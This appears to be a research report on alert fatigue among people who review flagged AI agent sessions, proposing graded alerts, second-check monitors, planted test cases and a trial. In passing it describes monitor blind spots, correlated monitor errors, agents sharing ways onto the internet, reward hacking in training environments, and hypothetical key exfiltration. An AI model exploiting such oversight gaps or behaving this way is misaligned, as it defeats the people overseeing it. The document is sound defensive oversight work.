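True attacks are very rare among the alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. A survey of 119 publications, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), cites this study as finding that only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks. That is about eight a day, and several may concern the same attack.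 Many intruders try to get in and fail, so the other 99.99% weren't all software errors.

No analyst could read 79,000 alerts a day, so analysts take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues describe some who silence whole categories of alert, skim for high-severity alerts, or trust the software's severity score too much. An attacker who knows these habits can act in ways that trigger only alerts in a category nobody reads. People who review AI would leave the same kind of gap if they looked only at the highest-level alerts, though at OpenAI and Anthropic software currently does most of this filtering, not the reviewer.

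It is much less clear whether false alerts make analysts worse at judging the true alerts they read. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked analysts about their experience of false alarms. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the analysts felt that they made worse decisions when false alarms kept coming. A cry-wolf effect could explain that feeling, but so could ordinary tiredness, and the study did not measure decisions. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce burnout and help analysts react promptly.

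*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether 12 employees of a security operations centre could tell which real alarms from their own workplace pointed to a true problem. They were right in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. Their judgement therefore seems more reliable than their written explanations, which an AI company might want to use to audit its reviewers. The study was small, though, and the analysts probably looked harder than they would at the end of a night shift because they knew a researcher wanted an explanation.

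For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed analysts and managers at security operations centres. They found disagreements between the two groups that the researchers thought could make the centres less effective. An AI company that asks only managers whether its alerts are useful may get a misleading answer.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues propose a formal definition of alert fatigue. A centre has it when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the centre can tolerate: the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision, the share of harmless alerts that they label malicious, and the fall in their accuracy during a shift. If *Q*(*t*) is an analyst's accuracy after *t* hours, the last quantity is

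Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

This definition can miss the cry-wolf effect completely when true alerts are rare. Suppose analysts receive 100,000 alerts, of which ten are true. Early in the shift, they catch all the true alerts but wrongly label one harmless alert in 1,000 as malicious, so they are right about 99.9% of the time. Later they give up and mark everything harmless, which means they miss every attack. Yet they look fine by all three measures, because they make a decision on every alert, label no harmless alert malicious, and are right 99.99% of the time.

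An AI company should therefore measure the share of true alerts that its reviewers act on, separately from their overall accuracy. To do this, the company needs cases where it knows whether the alert is true.

The survey also found little evidence of how well tools meant to help analysts perform in working centres. DeepCASE, for example, groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole group at once, and it cut the workload by about 90% in its evaluation. Most of the other systems had been tested only on benchmarks or in simulations. AI companies can use the methods, but they can't assume that the published gains will hold in daily use.

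### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them, which would be a separate problem from the alerts discussed so far. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least prepared when the machine fails and they have to step in.

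They also argue that careless approval could reinforce itself. Companies often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and may train the next version on them. Because tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour agents that write confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which would make careless approval even easier.

Mitchell and colleagues cite uneven evidence. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that users mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That falls well short of showing that reviewers miss more true alerts, and the paper contains no experiment of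 its own.

Most of this evidence also concerns people who supervise an agent while using it for their own work. A reviewer at OpenAI doesn't need the coding agent's task to succeed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping oversight separate from any benefit. But reviewers may lose skills in other ways. Someone who no longer writes code without help might find it harder to tell what a suspicious command does.

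Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an overseer has to follow an agent's series of actions as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a fair point about live supervision, but it applies less to a reviewer who reads a finished record and can take 20 minutes over it.

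Several of their remedies would suit reviewers:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation.
- The company plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them. Those who miss them get a break, a different task or more training.
- Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks.
- They regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they can still judge it.
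- Managers drop productivity targets that reward quick approval.

The planted errors look most useful, because they would let reviewers learn whether some of their decisions were right and would measure missed alerts directly. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. That could be a sign of fatigue, or that reviewers have learned to recognise harmless cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on it.

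### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

Reviewers can fail even if they trust every alert and never get tired. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of letting many agents work together. It also lists communication between agents that people can no longer read, which would leave reviewers with a record they couldn't check.

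If the invented company has ten reviewers who each spend five minutes on an alert, together they can read 120 alerts an hour. If 500 agents pick up the same bad habit from one another within an hour, and each triggers one alert, the reviewers will have 380 left, which will take about three more hours to read even if no more arrive. If alerts keep arriving at that rate, the backlog will grow by 380 every hour.

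All 500 alerts could be true, so this isn't a cry-wolf effect, and a more accurate monitor wouldn't solve it. Studies of air traffic controllers are little help here because they mostly concern conflicts between two aircraft at a time. Agents can spread a method among themselves, as they did in the Hugging Face incident when they used their message board to share ways of getting onto the internet. Merging alerts with a common cause would help only if the monitor can identify the cause. Otherwise the company needs software that can pause all the agents at once.

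### Reviewers who dismissed correct flags

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports one case in which people reviewing a monitor's output dismissed true warnings. The warnings concerned training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. If an environment has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to decide on each one. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and problems were appearing faster than it could fix them.

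In April, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long.

This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but the reviewers may instead have been short of time or disagreed with the monitor about what counted as cheating. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags they dismissed or how many of the remaining flags were false. Its response addresses more than one of these explanations, by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and by working with the people who build the environments to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria will do little to help reviewers who are short of time, and may give them more work.

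The case also differs from reviewing live agents. Reviewers can return to a flawed environment later, and flaws were far more common than serious incidents are. If reviewers dismiss true flags even under those conditions, it would be unwise to assume that they do better when true alerts are thousands of times rarer.

Nobody in these cases tested for the cry-wolf effect in AI reviewers by varying the share of false alerts and measuring how people responded to the true ones. The experiments on permission requests didn't do this either, and their participants were approving actions in advance, not investigating alerts. In its April report, Anthropic wrote that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models.

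AI companies could start with the tests they already run. OpenAI's staff knew which of the 1,000 or so alerts they had provoked themselves, so the company could count how many of those reviewers recognised as real misbehaviour and how long the reviewers took. It could then give some reviewers more false alerts than others and compare the results. If reviewers could tell a test from a real session, the study would measure only how they respond to tests.

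## A recommended alert design for AI reviewers, with worked numbers

Nobody has tested a complete alert design on people who review AI agents, so the design below combines evidence of uneven quality. In the table, field data come from people doing their jobs, and laboratory data come from experiments. A model is a calculation or simulation, and an inference is reasoning from evidence about something else.

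| Recommendation | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Define each level by the response it requires | Inference from cockpit rules, plus laboratory data in favour of grading |
| Pause the agent before asking a person about a dangerous step | Inference from experiments in which people approved dangerous commands |
| Send people no more alerts than they can read carefully | A model of a reviewer who tires |
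| Put a second check between the monitor and the reviewer | Field data from Anthropic on how few alerts then reach people, and a model for the numbers below |
| Label each piece of evidence with what it is about | Laboratory data, but only from AI models |
| State how often similar alerts have been true | Laboratory data |
| Plant test cases | Field data from an airport, plus laboratory data |
| Read a sample of the alerts that each suppression rule silences | Inference from air traffic control practice |

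### Three levels, set by the response

A cockpit alert's level depends on how soon the crew must respond, and the same rule suits alerts for AI reviewers. The times below are invented starting points, except for the 30 minutes, which OpenAI already allows for its most severe alerts.

| | Warning | Review | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response required | Act now, with the agent paused | Decide within a stated time | Read once a day |
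| Trigger | The agent is about to do serious harm that nobody could undo, such as sending out a private key | The agent has done something suspicious, but serious harm would take a further step or someone could undo it | The second check rejected the monitor's flag, or a rule silenced the alert |
| Presentation | A page to the reviewer on duty, in red, with its own sound | An amber item in a queue, without sound | One page of counts by type, with unusual changes at the top |
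| Deadline | Acknowledge within 5 minutes and decide within 30 | Four hours | The end of the next working day |
| If nobody answers | The agent stays paused, and software pages a second reviewer and then the head of security | Software blocks the agent's riskier actions, and the alert stays in the queue | Software notifies the team's manager but stops no agents |

An unanswered review alert should become a warning only if the agent does something more suspicious. If alerts moved up just because reviewers were late to answer them, one busy afternoon could fill the top level with weak alerts. More suspicious behavior can also bring back an alert that a reviewer has snoozed.

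A company could decide which level an event belongs to by adapting a method from *NextGen Air Traffic Control and Technical Operations Alarms and Alerts Evaluation* (Hah, Hallman and Williams, 2017). The researchers asked experienced controllers to rate each message on the consequences of not responding, its urgency and the time available. A message with high ratings on at least two of the three counted as an alarm. An agent that slowly copied customer records would rate high on consequences but low on the other two, so it would belong at the review level. These ratings are expert opinion, and Hah and colleagues did not measure whether using them improved controllers' responses.

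Some review alerts can wait for more evidence. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), an FAA-funded guide, describes software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. If a conflict is certain, the software alerts the controller 20 minutes before it. The less likely the conflict, the later the alert, to as late as ten minutes before. A monitor could likewise delay an alert based on weak evidence about an agent that has read a password file, as long as the agent can't reach an outside server in the meantime.

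The design also needs a plan for when many alerts arrive at once. The handbook cites an industrial standard that gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a rate operators can't manage. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes to read a record carefully would fall behind at a much lower rate. If several warnings have the same cause, software should group them under one sound and keep all the agents paused until someone has read the warnings.

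### Two checks and 60 reviews a day

Each day, the invented company's monitor flags nine of the ten harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose a slower, more thorough second check reads every flagged session. It keeps 95% of the true flags and 0.5% of the false ones, so 8.55 true and 50 false alerts a day reach reviewers. Suppose also that five of the true alerts and two of the false ones qualify as warnings.

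| | True a day | False a day | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by the second check | 8.55 | 50 | 15% |
| Of those, warnings | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Of those, review alerts | 3.55 | 48 | 7% |
| Rejected, and counted in the summary | 0.45 | about 9,950 | 0.005% |

Real alert levels can differ this way, though perhaps less sharply. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), a study of alerts about hospital patients, 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of stronger ones were true.

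The company's warnings are true often enough that most people in Getty and colleagues' experiment would have answered them quickly, but its review alerts are true less often than any the experiment tested. The review level therefore depends on people having enough time to check the record, because being able to check weakens the cry-wolf effect.

Suppose the company has enough staff for 60 careful reviews a day. At 20 minutes per review, that is 20 hours of work, or 20 reviews for each of three people. Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would not yet tire at that load, though a real one might.

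An average of 58.55 alerts a day barely fits within 60. If alerts arrive independently, more than 60 will arrive on about two days in five. Reviewers also need time for test cases and random checks. Capacity for about 85 reviews a day would cover two test cases, ten random checks and, on about 19 days in 20, all the alerts.

The company still misses 1.45 harmful sessions a day, one that the monitor doesn't flag and 0.45 that the second check rejects. Only random checks could reveal them, because reviewers would have no other reason to open those records. But reviewers can't do enough random checks to find many. Reading ten rejected sessions a day would turn up a harmful one about every six years, and reading ten unflagged sessions a day would turn up one about every 270 years.

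Software would have to do most of this work. A different and more thorough monitor could reread a random 10% of the sessions that no reviewer saw. About once a week, this sample would include one of the missed harmful sessions, though the monitor might not flag it. Reviewers would read only the sessions it flagged.

### When both checks make the same mistake

These numbers assume that the two checks err independently, meaning that a harmless session flagged by the monitor is no more likely than any other harmless session to be flagged by the second check. That is doubtful if both checks are language models, because the same harmless records may trigger both.

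Let *f*₁ be the monitor's false-alarm rate, *f*₂ the second check's false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless sessions, and *φ* the correlation between their false alarms. The share of harmless sessions that both flag is

*f*₁*f*₂ + *φ* × √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

With *f*₁ at 1% and *f*₂ at 0.5%, even a weak correlation overwhelms the reviewers.

| Correlation between false alarms | False alerts that reach people each day |
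|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | about 750 |
| 0.42 | about 3,000 |

The last row uses the average correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured between the errors of leading AI models from different companies. Those models were choosing the better of two answers, so the correlation between rare false alarms about agents could be higher or lower.

Shared mistakes are less of a problem for catching harm. If the monitor and the second check tend to miss the same harmful sessions, the second check rejects fewer of the harmful sessions the monitor caught.

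Using another company's model for the second check may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent models. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Mixing stronger and weaker models can help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges on one benchmark, and adding five open-weight models raised that to 3.83, although the larger group's majority vote wasn't always the most accurate.

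The second check would probably work better with different information, such as the user's original request and a list of the agent's permissions. The company should also measure the 0.5% on sessions that the monitor has flagged. A figure from ordinary sessions could make the second check look 60 times better than it is.

### What the second check should read

An agent's record often contains its own account of how carefully it worked. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these accounts, which they call procedural traces, affect an AI overseer. They tested five language models and did not have people judge the same cases.

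Each model decided whether to accept an assistant's choice of restaurant, which had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good food. The model could read customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and in those cases the page always included a review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the trace from nothing to a long account in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the restaurant's name.

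Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every trace length. But without the labels, false alarms rose from 39% of correct recommendations with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. The models could tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well with a detailed trace as with none, but they needed less evidence to reject one.

About 60% of the false alarms without labels came with the explanation that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. That explanation disappeared with labels. Under the longest trace, labels cut the worst model's false alarm rate from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, longer traces caused more false alarms in three of the five models. The other two, both made by Anthropic, changed little.

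A company should therefore label every piece of evidence with the agent, file or server it concerns. It should also try removing the agent's claims that it was careful before the record goes to the second check. This advice comes from 19 restaurant tasks in which the evidence of an error was always visible. When the evidence is incomplete, an agent's account might help an overseer find the problem.

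Assuming that half the cases were flawed, Chen and colleagues calculated that a detailed trace was worth including only if missing an error was at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The invented company's monitor flags 10,009 sessions a day, of which only nine are harmful. At the same error rates, a detailed trace would prevent one missed harmful session about every eight days but add 2,100 false alarms every day. It would be worth including only if a miss was at least about 17,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

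### What the reviewer should see

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend that an alert include the reason for it, the likelihood and urgency of the hazard, the response required and the time left. For AI reviewers, the alert also needs to point to the right place in a long record. A warning might look like this:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent copied a private key and tried to connect to a server it had never used before. |
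| Where in the record | Steps 212 to 215, with a link that opens the record there |
| Why the monitor flagged it | Private keys may not leave the company's network. The user had asked only for a fix to a failing test. |
| How likely it is to be true | Of 630 similar alerts in the past 90 days, 450 (71%) were true. |
| Actions open to the reviewer | Keep the agent paused and call security, ask the user, let it continue without a network connection, or let it continue |
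| Time left | The agent is paused. Decide by 14:35. |

Reviewers shouldn't have to search elsewhere for these details. Hah and colleagues recommended replacing general messages on controllers' screens, such as "OUTAGE", with a list of what has failed. The advice came from interviews with only six controllers, but it takes little work to follow. They also showed a red conflict marker covering other information on the screen, so a reviewer's warning should not hide the record it refers to.

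The amount of detail in an alert should depend on its level. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin advise that when a danger is immediate, an alert should give only the information needed to act, and that it should give more when there is time to read it. A warning could fit on one screen, while a review alert could include the user's full request and the agent's earlier steps.

The likelihood should come from past outcomes, not from the model's stated confidence. The worst overseer in Chen and colleagues' study had an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a reviewer couldn't have used those numbers to spot its mistakes.

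Showing a reviewer that only 7% of similar alerts were true may also lead them to skip the current one, as students in Bliss and colleagues' study often did with unreliable alarms. The alert should therefore state what could happen if it is true, and the company should measure whether reviewers still open the record.

The handbook offers a way to improve a draft alert before anyone relies on it. At least three controllers rate it from 0 to 5 on 15 properties, such as how noticeable it is and whether they can suppress it. They discuss the most important properties in an interview and then rate a revised version. In a trial of the method on a new alarm for dangerous winds, 62 controllers who had not seen the design before largely agreed with the choices, but their approval doesn't show that they would respond faster or miss fewer dangers.

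### A regular review of each rule

An unreliable monitor can damage reviewers' trust in reliable ones. The handbook describes experiments in which people used a system with eight signals. When one signal was sometimes wrong, they quickly lost trust in the other seven, even though those were always right. A company with several monitors should therefore show which one raised each alert, and quickly repair or remove the worst ones.

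Once a month, staff could look at how many alerts each rule raised, how many were true, and how long reviewers spent on them. If a rule has raised 300 alerts and none was true, its alerts are probably true less than 1% of the time. That is a good reason to move the rule to the daily summary, unless the harm it covers is so serious that the cost rule still justifies an alert.

Suppression rules need a different check, because nobody normally sees the alerts they silence. When a US air traffic facility creates an area without Conflict Alerts, staff formally review 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered one there. If an alert would have been appropriate, the facility removes the area. An AI company could do the same for a rule that silences alerts about deletions in a test folder. If the rule silenced 50 alerts a day, reviewers would read ten of them, so the company could check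 only a few such rules at a time. Reading 20% of everything that the second check rejected would mean about 2,000 reviews a day, more than this staff could handle.

Each rule should also have a written reason, an owner and an expiry date. The expiry date would force someone to decide whether to renew a temporary rule, such as the one that suppressed low-altitude alerts at Guam.

### Planted test cases

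To find out whether reviewers still respond, the company should record how many true alerts they act on before the deadline and how long they take. It often can't tell which alerts from real sessions were true, so it can plant invented sessions where it knows whether an alert is true.

Airports already do this with X-ray machines that add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of passengers' bags, then show the screener whether the item was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare.

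Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find how many images it takes to score a person fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. If a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

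Reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose the invented company plants two cases a day and shares all its reviews among six people. After six months, each person will have seen about 60 planted cases. The formula then gives a reliability of about 0.58, which is too low to compare individuals, let alone punish them. But the team's total of about 360 cases would be enough to measure a team response rate of 80% to within about four percentage points.

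The airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and imitation bombs. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to catch these real objects, but they caught a smaller share of them than of the planted images. An AI company should likewise expect its test results to overstate how well reviewers handle real attacks.

Reviewers should learn the result of each test soon afterward, including what they missed. They should also hear what investigators later found about the real alerts they handled, much as airlines can give pilots feedback on their responses to resolution advisories.

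The company also needs to test the software by planting cases earlier, in the monitor's input. If the second check keeps 95% of true flags, about 200 cases would measure that rate to within three percentage points. Software can remove these cases before they take up reviewers' time.

### How test cases can mislead

Reviewers may recognise a planted test. Buser and colleagues cite research at one airport in which screeners judged roughly a third of planted images unrealistic. Invented agent sessions could look unrealistic too, for example if a made-up customer's name appears nowhere else. The safest source of tests is probably a real incident with the names and passwords changed.

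Screeners' scores also rose over the years. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had come to know the pictures. As average scores passed 90%, they became less useful for telling people apart. The company should replace old cases and add harder ones when nearly everyone passes.

Knowing that a case isn't a test can also be dangerous, because a screener who learns that an image contains no planted item may assume the bag is safe. Reviewers should find out whether an alert was a test only after their final decision, and nobody should be able to look it up beforehand.

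Planting cases also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for targets that appeared only occasionally. Adding screens with a planted target made the students better at finding the others. In one experiment, they found 74% of targets with the extra screens and 69% without. This is probably mainly because the extra screens made targets seem more common, though students who also got feedback did better still.

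This is an advantage for a company that wants its reviewers to stay alert, but it means that test results can't show how reviewers would perform if the tests stopped. When the planted targets were always the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. Similarly, a reviewer tested only on stolen keys might get no better at noticing sabotaged code. The tests should therefore cover every kind of harm the company cares about, including kinds it has never seen in practice. It is uncertain how far results from letters on a screen apply to long written records.

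### A trial of graded alerts

The company could test the grading, the most important part of this design, in a randomised trial. Each reviewer would work with a graded design and a single-level design for four weeks at a time, in random order. Under the graded design, alerts that people must read would arrive as warnings or review alerts. Under the single-level design, the same alerts would arrive in one queue, with the same colour and sound. They would also omit the likelihood, because reviewers could otherwise use it to sort the alerts themselves. The trial would therefore measure the combined effect of levels and likelihoods.

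Software would pause dangerous agents in both groups, so that any difference between them came from the reviewers and no agent did extra harm because of the trial. Both groups would also get the same daily summary.

The main measure would be the share of planted harmful cases in which the reviewer took a correct action before the deadline. Staff who don't know which design a reviewer will see should set each deadline and list the correct actions in advance. Half of the cases should be at the warning level and half at the review level. Counting both levels together would keep faster responses to warnings from hiding a failure to read review-level alerts.

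Detecting a rise from 80% to 90% would take about 200 planted cases under each design. If the company planted six a day and left out the first week of every four-week period while reviewers adjusted, it would have about 250 for each design after 16 weeks. It might need more, because responses from the same reviewer tend to be similar. Six planted cases a day would also make true alerts seem more common than usual, so the trial could show which design works better but not how well reviewers respond on an ordinary day.

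The company should also compare response times, the number of harmless agents that reviewers stopped, and the share of alerts that nobody decided on, which Ndichu and colleagues treat as a sign of alert fatigue. If reviewers handled warnings better under the graded design but left more review alerts unread, the company could shorten the review queue and run the trial again.
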